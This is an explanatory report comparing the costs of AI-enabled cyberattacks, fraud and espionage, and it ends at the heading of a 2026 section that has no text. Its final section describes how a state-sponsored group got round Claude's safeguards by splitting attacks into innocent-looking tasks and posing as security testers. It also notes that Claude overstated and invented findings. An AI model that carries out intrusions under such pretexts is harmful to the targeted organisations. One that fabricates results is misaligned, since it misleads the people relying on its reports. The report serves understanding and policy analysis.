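# How catastrophic are AI-enabled cyberattacks compared with fraud and espionage?

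## What counts as a catastrophic cyberattack, and how does it differ from fraud and espionage?

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to get into, disrupt or damage computers, networks or data without their owner's consent. Criminals carry out such attacks every day for money, and intelligence services for secrets. A few attacks do much more damage. The most costly so far was probably NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017 and which spread to companies around the world. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at about $10 billion. Online fraud often needs no break-in, and its victims together lose far more than that every year.

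AI could add to the harm from cyberattacks, fraud and espionage, because the same models can draft persuasive messages and search programs for flaws. How these harms compare depends partly on evidence and partly on what people choose to count.

### Crime, fraud, spying and destruction

A National Academies panel of US experts on crime statistics found no definition of cybercrime that everyone accepts (*Cybercrime Classification and Measurement*, 2025). The most common way to classify cybercrimes is by how much they depend on a computer.

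Cyber-dependent crime is crime against computers or data, such as hacking. The criminals usually want money and attack anyone whose systems they can get into. Victims lose access to their data, pay for repairs and sometimes pay a ransom. For example, a gang might encrypt a hospital's records and demand payment for the key.

Cyber-enabled fraud is deception for money carried out through digital technology, which extends the reach of an old offence. The fraudster manipulates a person's judgement, and the harm is mostly the money that the person hands over. For example, a scammer may court a stranger online for weeks and then recommend a fake investment. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, call this "cyber-assisted" crime, but some criminologists keep that label for offences in which the computer is incidental, such as a physical attack on someone whom the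 attacker lured by message. Estimates of total cost depend on definitions like these. Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, an official estimate for England and Wales, leave out ransomware because it falls under a different law, while Lukosiute and colleagues add ransomware and fraud together.

Cyber espionage is covert entry into the computer systems of governments and firms to obtain secret or commercially valuable information. The spy leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A victim who does notice may struggle for a long time to work out what the spy took and how a rival could use it. In 2015 China obtained security clearance data on millions of Americans from the US government's personnel office. This harmed national security, but no money was stolen.

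A destructive attack is meant to wipe data, stop services or damage equipment, as Russia did in its attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. It harms the system's owner and everyone who relied on the system. If many organisations depend on the same system, one incident can harm all of them at once, which makes it a systemic event.

These categories overlap. Thieves carry out most data breaches to get personal information for resale, according to Lukosiute and colleagues, and a substantial part of fraud relies on that information, so fraud victims bear some of the loss from a company's breach. Ransomware affects files much as a destructive attack does, whatever the motive. An intruder with administrator rights can copy files this year and delete them next year, and an owner who discovers the intruder cannot tell from the access alone whether to expect spying or sabotage.

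### How an attack gets in and spreads

Most software contains flaws, some of which let an outsider do things the owner never intended. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to take control of a system or disrupt it. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it take different skills. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch (an update that fixes the flaw) exists. After the maker learns of the flaw, attackers can keep using it until the maker releases a patch and users install it, and both steps take time.

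An exploit gets the attacker into a computer, and the payload is the part of the malicious software that then does what the attacker wants. In ransomware the payload encrypts files, and the criminals then sell the victim the key. In spyware it copies information and sends it out. The same exploit can therefore serve a thief, a spy or a saboteur. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency, an intelligence service, had developed. By the end of June other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which both made data unusable on many computers.

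Both were worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer without the attacker targeting each one. Some worms spread only if people open an attachment, while others need no help. Halstead and Righetti call the sort of code that makes the second kind possible today an "elite exploit". It needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with an administrator's privileges or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems. Such a worm can do more harm without more effort from the attacker, who does about the same work for a thousand victims as for a million. A fraudster has to deceive each victim, even with automated messages.

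Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as power stations, pipelines and water works. An attack on them can damage machines as well as data. The Stuxnet worm broke centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, though Halstead and Righetti judge such damage very hard to cause.

### What goes into the bill

Lukosiute and colleagues sort the costs of cybercrime into four types, and a single ransomware attack can involve all four. The ransom is a direct loss because the money goes from the victim to the criminal. Consultants' fees, replacement computers, lawyers and fines are response costs. The security staff and software the victim paid for beforehand are defence costs. Lost production, lost customers and the value of any stolen trade secrets are indirect costs.

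Their own worldwide total leaves out indirect costs because estimating them takes so much subjective judgement. The omission matters less for fraud, where much of the harm is the stolen money. But it excludes the value of secrets stolen through espionage and most of the cost of work stopped by destructive attacks. Halstead and Righetti do count lost revenue when they estimate the damage from worms, so comparing the cost of a worm with the yearly cost of cybercrime means comparing a figure that includes interrupted business with one that mostly excludes it.

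Victims' costs also differ from criminals' income. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) defines the cost to society as the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs, and counts criminal revenue separately. The cost can be far larger than the revenue. A thief who strips copper wire from a railway signal may earn a little cash and leave a repair bill in the tens of thousands. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

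Economists distinguish transfers from losses to society. A fraud that takes $1,000 is a transfer because the fraudster gains what the victim loses, while a worm that wipes $1,000 worth of data causes a loss to society because nobody gains. Brand and Price (2000), in *The Economic and Social Costs of Crime*, which later British government estimates build on, nonetheless count stolen property as a cost because the victim did not want the transfer and the property leaves the legal economy. They exclude insurance payouts, because both sides entered the contract voluntarily, but include the staff and offices that insurers need to handle claims. The framework in the Home Office's *Understanding the costs of cyber crime* (2018) also excludes fines on companies that failed to protect data, treating them as transfers, whereas Lukosiute and colleagues include them.

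Fraud costs society a great deal even if the stolen money is excluded as a transfer from victim to criminal. Cornwell and Watkins put the cost of fraud against individuals in England and Wales at £9.2 billion in the year to March 2024, of which fraudsters took £3.2 billion. The other £6 billion or so covers emotional harm, lost work, health care and the efforts of banks, police and courts. The £1.9 billion for emotional harm is a soft figure because it depends on the government's value for a year in full health, which was £70,000 in 2022 prices. Still, because of these other costs, a billion dollars of fraud and a billion dollars of destroyed data differ less than they would if fraud only moved money.

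### Putting rare and routine losses on one scale

Last year's losses are a poor guide to rare events because none may have happened that year. Analysts therefore use expected annual loss, which is calculated by multiplying each possible event's yearly probability by its cost and adding up the results. In a hypothetical world with only two possible events, a wave of ransomware might have a 90% chance of happening in any year and cost $1 billion, while a destructive worm might have a 2% chance and cost $100 billion.

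0.90 × $1 billion + 0.02 × $100 billion = $0.9 billion + $2 billion = $2.9 billion

The expected annual loss of $2.9 billion is an average that no actual year would match. Losses are $1 billion in most years and $100 billion or slightly more about once in fifty years, when the worm occurs. Yet the worm accounts for over two-thirds of the expected loss. Tail risk is the share of expected loss that comes from very rare, very large events like this one, and it is the hardest share to check. If the worm's true annual probability were 1%, the expected loss would be $1.9 billion; at 4%, it would be $4.9 billion. Experience would not quickly settle which is right, because the chance of going 25 years without such a worm is 78% if the annual probability is 1% and still 36% if it is 4%.

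Halstead and Righetti separate baseline risk, the harm to expect without further improvements in AI, from marginal risk, the harm that AI adds. "Uplift" is the usual word for an AI-caused increase in what an attacker can do or in the harm done. Suppose new AI tools raised the yearly chance of the worm from 2% to 5%. The baseline would still be $2.9 billion, but the total would rise to $5.9 billion, so the marginal risk would be $3 billion. If the tools instead made the ransomware wave 20% more expensive, the marginal risk would be $0.18 billion.

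Subtracting the baseline keeps analysts from blaming AI for harm that attackers could have done anyway, but the result depends on the baseline's date and on whether analysts count AI's help to defenders, who can use it to find and patch flaws first. Halstead and Righetti's formula for marginal damage assumes no benefit to defenders, so the true difference could be smaller, or even negative. They also surveyed experts between July 2025 and January 2026, before models became much better at writing exploits later in 2026.

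### Who is able to attack

The probability of an attack depends on how many people can launch it. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five threat actor levels, adapting a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. The most demanding operation an attacker can run determines its level.

| Level | Staff and time for one operation | Budget for one operation | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
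| TA1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| TA2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies | 100–1,000 |
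| TA4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| TA5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The numbers in the last column are rough because they come from a survey of about twenty people. The scale is also simplified, in that a state counts as one actor no matter how many hacking teams it has, and everyone at a level counts as equally capable. Budgets rise tenfold from each level to the next, except between TA2 and TA3 and between TA4 and TA5, where they rise a hundredfold.

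The table helps to explain the concern about AI. For every state at TA5 there are between 2,000 and 20,000 individuals at TA2. An AI tool that gave even a small fraction of those individuals one of a state's abilities would multiply the number of people who could launch a major attack, though not all of them would want to.

### How large is catastrophic?

There is no generally agreed definition of "catastrophic". SB 53, a California law on AI safety, sets the threshold at $1 billion of economic harm, while the AI company OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the term for far worse harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. The NotPetya cyberattack caused about $10 billion of damage, which is ten times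 California's threshold but far short of the harm Chin describes.

A workable scale for the damage from a single cyberattack has four levels: $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. The levels are far apart because the estimates are too uncertain to support finer distinctions. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think a worst-case version of either worm could plausibly have done damage on the order of $100 billion. No cyberattack has come close to $1 trillion, which is about 1% of the world's yearly output.

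A scale in dollars can't measure deaths or shifts in power between states, so those need separate treatment. Lukosiute and colleagues put the yearly cost of cybercrime, including fraud, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but that total comes from a great many small incidents. If "catastrophic" has to mean a single dramatic event, ordinary fraud can't qualify no matter how much it costs in total.

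## How much do fraud and other cybercrime cost, and how much has AI added?

Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, estimate that fraud and other cybercrime cost the world about $500 billion a year. They are 90% confident that the total lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion. AI's share is much less certain. In 2025 people reported $893 million of losses to the FBI in complaints that mentioned AI. That figure leaves out losses where the victim never knew that the criminal had used AI, and it probably includes some losses that would have happened without AI.

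### How the $500 billion estimate works

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, 20 of which they calculated from other organisations' data. Their own total is the sum of losses by individuals, losses by businesses and other organisations, and spending on defence. They based the losses on surveys rather than crime reports, because a large survey also reaches victims who never reported the crime.

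The business figure starts with a 2025 British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year 43% of firms had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered harm from it, such as stolen money or lost access to files. The worst incident cost a harmed firm £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms, including the many that lost nothing, this comes to about $726 each:

0.43 × 0.16 × £8,260 ≈ £568 ≈ $726

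Firms gave the cost of only their worst incident, so Lukosiute and colleagues triple the figure to allow for the others. They multiply by the 1.43 million British firms that have employees, then by 1.8 to include the public sector, and finally by 32, because the world economy is about 32 times the size of Britain's:

$726 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

They report this as roughly $200 billion.

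The weakest step is the tripling, which is a guess. They estimate that firms that noticed attacks had about 20 a year on average. The world total would be $60 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost as much as the worst. They think the low end is more likely, because a firm's worst incident usually does much of the year's damage. The average cost may also depend heavily on whether one of Britain's largest employers took part, since fewer than 80 of the firms in the cost data had 250 or more employees and some British employers have over 100,000. The government department behind the survey warns against extrapolating from its cost data.

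The figure for individuals comes from a survey in the summer of 2020, in which Breen, Herley and Redmiles questioned roughly 10,000 American adults about six crimes. Multiplying the share of adults who fell victim to each crime by the average loss gives an expected loss of about $49 per adult per year.

| Crime | Share of adults affected | Average loss | Expected loss per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
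| Bank or card fraud | 1.08% | $3,546 | $38.37 |
| Paying an advance fee for a promised benefit | 0.28% | $1,659 | $4.65 |
| Goods paid for but not delivered | 3.21% | $117 | $3.74 |
| Goods delivered but not paid for | 0.34% | $419 | $1.44 |
| Extortion, including ransomware | 0.12% | $759 | $0.88 |
| Overpayment scams | 0.05% | $376 | $0.20 |

Bank and card fraud makes up more than three-quarters of the total, although only about 1% of respondents had lost money to it. Most of the worldwide figure for individuals therefore comes from the answers of roughly a hundred people.

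To get from $49 to the world, Lukosiute and colleagues add 25% for inflation and divide by 0.30, because the six crimes made up about 30% of the crimes against individuals in FBI complaint data. They then multiply by 267 million American adults and by 3.8, the ratio of world output to US output:

$49.27 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $208 billion

The 30% share dates from 2019. Lukosiute and colleagues also give a share of 14% for 2024, after large growth in investment scams, which the survey did not cover. Their table lists 14% as the input, but the calculation beside it uses 30%. Dividing by 0.14 instead would raise individual losses to about $450 billion and the worldwide total to about $750 billion. The $500 billion estimate may therefore well be too low, although the higher total is still within the 90% interval.

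Three market research firms estimate worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a rough midpoint but count only half of it, because some of the money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. They assumed the share of one half, and they could not check how the firms reached their numbers.

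$200 billion + $200 billion + $100 billion = $500 billion

The outline of their paper mentions another range, $200 billion to $550 billion, without explaining it. The interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion is the better one to use because it has a stated confidence level and better reflects how many of the inputs are guesses.

The total leaves out most indirect costs, such as lost sales and stolen secrets. It also leaves out victims' distress, the suffering of people whom gangs force to work in scam centres, and the cost of undiscovered break-ins. Scaling by economic output adds an error of unknown size, because it assumes that criminals take the same share of every country's economy, which is probably false. For example, the security company Kaspersky found that ransomware is less common in Russia and its neighbours than elsewhere, perhaps because many ransomware gangs live there.

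### Why other totals differ so much

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a far smaller number, $20.9 billion in reported losses, 26% more than in 2024. IC3, the Internet Crime Complaint Center, collects reports of online crime from the public, mostly in the United States, and received about a million complaints in 2025. Cyber-enabled fraud accounted for 85% of the losses, and investment scams alone for $8.6 billion. Figures from the Federal Trade Commission, another US agency, are similar, with $7.9 billion lost to investment scams, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

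Complaint data miss most crimes. A former head of IC3 said that only 10% to 12% of American victims filed a complaint in 2016, and British estimates of reporting rates are not much higher. The data are especially incomplete for ransomware. The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of just $32 million. Some victims gave no amount, and the FBI normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs. It also leaves out attacks reported directly to its field offices. By comparison, *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) cites $814 million in ransom payments for 2024.

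Estimates can correct for this, but only crudely. Lukosiute and colleagues took the FBI's $16.6 billion for 2024, multiplied it by ten for unreported crime and by 3.8 for the rest of the world, and got $631 billion. If victims reported 90% of crimes, which is hardly plausible, the same method would give about $70 billion.

A tenfold correction for unreported losses is probably too big, because people who lose more are more likely to complain. The best evidence for this comes from *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026), which surveyed 10,593 adults online and found that about one victim in ten had made an official report. Fraud victims who went to the police or the official reporting service had lost a median of A$600, compared with A$200 for those who did not. Complaints also overstate the final loss when victims later get money back. Australian fraud victims who lost money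 recovered 31% of it on average.

Surveys reach victims who don't report fraud, but a few large losses can distort their averages. Australian fraud victims' mean loss, after recoveries, fell from A$10,409 in the 2024 survey to A$3,022 in 2025. The 71% drop was not statistically significant, because a handful of people with very large losses had pushed up the 2024 figure. The median loss in 2025 was A$180. A national estimate based on the mean would have shown fraud losses falling sharply, even though the share of respondents who fell victim rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

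Company losses are just as lopsided. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites an analysis by Romanosky of more than 12,000 incidents, in which the average cost was $6 million and the median was $170,000. Publicised incidents tend to be the expensive ones, so multiplying the number of attacks by the average cost in a database like this can give an inflated total.

Other estimates cover only fraud by scam centres, which hold hundreds of thousands of people in South-East Asia and elsewhere and force them to defraud strangers online. A United Nations agency estimated that the criminal networks behind this fraud take in $27 billion to $37 billion a year. The United States Institute of Peace got $64 billion by assuming that each worker brings in $350 a day. Lukosiute and colleagues could find no source for the $350, and their own guess is $35 billion to $111 billion. These estimates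 are consistent with individual losses of about $200 billion worldwide, but they are only weak evidence for that figure, because nobody knows what share of all scammers work in the centres.

Estimates in the trillions usually measure something other than actual losses. In 2018 RAND published three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what businesses could lose if attacks succeeded, without accounting for how likely the attacks are. The $10.1 trillion model treats every asset as vulnerable, including cornfields. The $22.5 trillion model applies the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents to whole industries, as if every company had been hit that badly. Lukosiute and colleagues note that RAND did not set out to measure actual losses, and that $22.5 trillion would be about 22% of the world's output.

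The most widely quoted figure comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) gives the company's prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, about 500 times the losses reported to the FBI. It lists many types of cost, including stolen money, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, but gives no method for measuring them. A security consultancy sponsored the publication, which quotes the consultancy's founder as an expert.

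The $10.5 trillion figure is an extrapolation. Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), from the same company, describes it as "compounding upward from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021". Growth of 15% a year turns $6 trillion into $10.5 trillion in four years, so the figure doesn't depend on how much cybercrime occurred in that time. Academic papers have repeated the prediction. *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021), for instance, cites it as evidence that cybercrime is growing, and attributes the $3 trillion starting point to the World Economic Forum.

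Stolen secrets and lost business could add a lot to the $500 billion, so the true total could exceed $1 trillion. But Cybersecurity Ventures has published no evidence for its estimate, which is twenty times the $500 billion.

### What is known about AI-assisted fraud and extortion

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 figures. It found 22,364, which accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams.

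| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Job scams | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | $3 million | $122 million | 2.4% |
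| Ransomware | $0 | $32 million | 0% |
| All crimes, including others | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

The FBI describes several ways criminals use AI. Investment scammers use it to generate thousands of different conversations at once and to make fake videos of celebrities or chief executives recommending a scheme. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money, using AI to help write the email or clone the manager's voice. In "distress" scams, callers clone the voice of a relative who supposedly needs money in an emergency. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these scams in 2025. Some applicants for remote jobs also use AI to disguise their voices in online interviews. The direct losses from these interviews are small because the aim is usually to get into the employer's network.

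The FBI counts a complaint toward the $893 million if it contains any reference to AI. A scammer who advertises an "AI trading system" that doesn't exist could therefore add to the total without using AI. News outlets have nonetheless presented the figure as the cost of AI-assisted crime, as in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The count also misses cases where the victim didn't notice the use of AI. AI-related investment losses were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI concludes from this that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI. The problem is worse for ransomware. Victims see the locked files and the ransom note but not how the attackers wrote their software, so the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned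 AI are weak evidence of how often attackers used it.

Even a perfect count of crimes involving AI would not measure uplift, the harm that AI adds. Investment and romance scams were common before chatbots, and many of the victims would have lost money to a human scammer with a script. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. If all the AI-related losses were new that year and caused by AI, they would account for about a fifth of the rise. The real share could be lower, because some of the losses would have happened anyway, or higher, because victims did not recognise some cases. The FBI has no 2024 figure for AI-related losses to compare with.

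A worldwide figure takes even more guesswork. Multiplying the $893 million by the factors that Lukosiute and colleagues applied to the FBI's total gives $4 billion to $34 billion a year. This is a rough range for losses in which victims would mention AI, not an estimate of what AI has added.

Evidence from the security industry is mixed too. Braue cites an opinion survey by Darktrace, a company that sells cyber defences, in which 78% of more than 1,500 security executives said that AI-powered threats were having a significant impact on their organisations. He also cites data from the telecoms company Verizon showing that the share of data breaches involving social engineering, in which attackers manipulate people, fell from 22% to 17% in a year, although fluent AI-written messages might have been expected to raise it. The number of such attacks may not have fallen, however, because other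 kinds of breach may have grown faster.

### Why a $100 billion increase could go unnoticed

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% rise caused by AI would add $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think criminals could cause a rise that large just by carrying out existing kinds of attack more efficiently. A 2% rise would add $10 billion, and a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion, the threshold in California's SB 53.

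The result depends on the baseline. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, AI would have to double it to add $100 billion, but if it costs $1 trillion, a 10% rise would be enough. The $500 billion also includes $100 billion of defence spending. If that spending stayed the same, losses would have to grow by 25%, from $400 billion to $500 billion.

Such a rise would be hard to see in any existing data. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 26% in 2025, but nobody can say how much of that growth came from AI rather than from other changes in crime or victims' greater willingness to report. Meanwhile, the average cost of a data breach fell from $4.88 million in 2024 to $4.44 million in 2025, according to the IBM reports that Braue and the honeynet paper cite. A 20% rise is also small compared with the uncertainty in the worldwide total, whose upper bound is ten times its lower bound.

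Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest looking for AI's effects more directly. Researchers could search malicious software for signs of AI-written code, follow what criminals say about AI tools on their forums, and watch how fraud gangs hire. If chatbots become cheaper and better at scamming than people, gangs may need fewer forced workers, though they may want more if AI makes each worker more productive. A standing panel of experts would then combine this evidence with tests of AI models and judge whether the harm from a given type of crime had risen by, say, 20%. The panel would still be making a judgement, but it would not have to wait for the yearly totals to change.

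AI also helps defenders, and security companies have a strong commercial reason to use it. Suppose AI increased losses from attacks by 20%, but AI defences then prevented a tenth of those losses. Losses would rise from $400 billion to $432 billion instead of $480 billion. With somewhat better defences, they would fall below $400 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that AI could reduce the net harm from cybercrime. However, any extra money organisations spend on AI defences is part of the cost.

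The benefits may also be uneven. Large companies and rich countries do most of the security spending, so small firms, hospitals and poorer countries may get much less help from AI. Criminals can move to easier targets, as they may have done in Australia after banks tightened their controls against identity crime. Voce and Morgan found that between 2024 and 2025 the share of people whose financial accounts criminals had broken into fell from 17.7% to 15.8%, while the share who experienced other kinds of identity theft, which can involve accounts with phone companies, health services or the government, rose from 4.8% to 5.7%.

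## How much harm does espionage do, and how is AI used in it?

Nobody has a reliable figure for what espionage costs, which is partly why the $500 billion total for cybercrime leaves out stolen secrets. The best-known American estimate of intellectual property theft goes up to $600 billion a year, but most of that comes from assuming that losses equal a certain share of national output. AI agents now do much of the work in some spying campaigns. Investigators have documented how fast these campaigns move and how many organisations they reach, but know much less about what the spies gained.

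### Why a stolen secret has no obvious price

Suppose a company spends $100 million designing an engine and a rival copies the drawings. The company loses little beyond the cost of cleaning up its network if the rival can't build the engine, but it could lose far more than $100 million if the rival sells a cheaper version for a decade. On the day of the theft, nobody knows which will happen, even if the company already knows what the rival took.

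State secrets are even harder to value, because informants' names and war plans have no market price. A foreign government may use them years later to arrest someone or win a negotiation, and the government that lost them has good reasons not to disclose the theft.

### Attempts to measure commercial espionage

The Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private panel that included former officials and executives, estimated in 2017 that such theft cost the United States $225 billion to $600 billion a year. Trade secrets accounted for $180 billion to $540 billion of this, and counterfeit goods and pirated software for the rest. The trade-secret range is 1% to 3% of US GDP, which was then about $18 trillion. The percentages come from a 2014 study by the accountancy firm PwC and the non-profit CREATe.org, which lacked data on actual thefts and based its estimate on the size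 of other illicit activities, such as corruption and money laundering. The range also includes secrets stolen by dishonest employees, so it would not measure hacking alone even if the percentages were right.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers based its 2018 estimate on better evidence, including share prices. It compared how a company's share price moved after news of an attack with how it would be expected to move given the wider market. If a company worth $10 billion falls by 3% when the expected fall was 1%, the unexplained loss is $200 million. Companies lost about 0.8% of their value on average in the week after such news. The average loss was $498 million, but the median was only $15 million. The council estimated that malicious cyber activity, including ordinary crime as well as spying, cost the United States $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016.

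Share prices move for many reasons, and Lukosiute and colleagues note that it is statistically difficult to tie one company's results to one event. Investors also can't react to a theft that nobody has discovered. When a company announces a theft, investors know even less than its managers about what was taken, and a fall in the share price may reflect expected lawsuits more than lost technology.

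Other researchers, such as Ciuriak and Ptashkina in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (2021), start from court cases. These examine a theft in detail but can still produce very different figures for the loss. The Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel stole control software from its US supplier, American Superconductor, through one of the supplier's employees. The US Justice Department said that the supplier lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value, the judge found losses of more than $550 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay $57.5 million. Some of the fall in the share price came from Sinovel's refusal to accept deliveries it had ordered, and this effect is hard to separate from that of the theft. Court cases also provide little evidence about state hackers, whom victims can seldom identify and almost never bring to trial.

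Researchers can use historical records to measure the thief's gain instead of the victim's loss. Glitz and Meyersson, in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), used the files of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which logged the information its informants sent from 1970 to 1989. They matched these reports to industries and found that productivity caught up faster with West Germany in industries that received more of them. They estimate that without the spying the average productivity gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points wider. A small number of high-quality reports produced most of the gain.

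This is the best evidence that stolen technology can help a whole economy, but it may not apply to hacking today. Western export controls kept East Germany from buying much of what it stole, so the information was probably worth more there than it would be to a country with open trade. Productivity in a planned economy is also hard to measure, and East Germany remained far behind despite two decades of successful spying.

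The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are too complex to copy from plans alone. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and comes from the experience of engineers, suppliers and test teams. China has spied extensively on American aircraft programmes but has long struggled to build a good engine for its stealth fighters, which fits their argument.

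The argument is weaker for software, since Sinovel could run the stolen turbine code without learning how to write it. It is also weaker when the thief already has most of the skills and lacks only one part of a design. China's carmakers and electronics firms are in that position far more often than East Germany's factories were. Commercial espionage therefore does real harm, but the evidence doesn't show whether the yearly loss is closer to $10 billion or to several hundred billion.

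### Clean-up bills and strategic losses

The costs that victims do record can be large. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015, Chinese hackers took records on about 22 million people. One estimate puts the cost of the response at about $760 million, or roughly $34 per person. That is 38 times the highest average cost per US incident in the databases that CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020) compares, which range from $394,000 to $19.9 million. (CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.)

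Much of the $760 million went to credit monitoring and identity protection, which guard against fraud, but the spies had other uses for the files. Applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, foreign contacts and some of their medical history, and the files also included 5.6 million people's fingerprints. A rival service could use these to find officials who might be open to blackmail, or to spot intelligence officers posing as diplomats. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy as a precaution, and the $760 million does not include the cost of doing so.

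In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators uncovered in December 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid its own code in updates to a widely used network management program. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the spies went further into the systems of nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. BitSight and Kovrr, two firms that analyse cyber risk, estimated insured losses of $90 million. That figure is a poor measure even of clean-up costs, because government agencies, the main targets, generally don't buy cyber insurance. It also excludes the value of the information the spies took, including months of officials' email.

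Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, broke into at least nine telecoms companies in 2024. The hackers allegedly gained access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and several leading Democrats (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*). They also reached systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, so China could have learned which of its agents the United States was watching.

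Fortune (2024) reported that months after the discovery, US officials still did not know the true scope of the attack or how much access the hackers retained. ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* reports that the group had altered routers to stay in the networks for a long time. By August 2025 the FBI and its allies had counted targets in 80 countries, including more than 200 American companies. The harm from what China learned from the calls can't be priced the way a new router can.

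An FBI official quoted by CyberScoop said that Salt Typhoon got in through basic weaknesses, without using zero-days. This matters for AI's likely effect because current AI tools are especially good at trying known weaknesses on many targets at once.

### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of a spying operation in which AI agents did most of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

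Human operators chose the targets. Software the group had written then divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to many copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing clients' defences. The operators stepped in again to approve the use of an exploit, the use of stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to steal. The group appears to have handed its access to other teams once it had what it wanted.

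Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. In one of its examples, finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, searching and copying a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In both, people supplied at most a seventh of the total time. That share understates their importance, since people chose whom to attack and built the system that coordinated the agents.

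Claude also slowed the group down because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica in November 2025 that several outside specialists questioned Anthropic's claim of 90% autonomy and saw little new in a campaign that used well-known hacking tools and broke into few of its targets. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let them check its account. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which said the attackers made thousands of requests per second. They made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The doubts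 about how much AI added were reasonable at the time. In 2026, several other organisations independently saw state hackers using AI agents in this way, so it is now much harder to doubt that they do.

### AI-assisted spying in 2026

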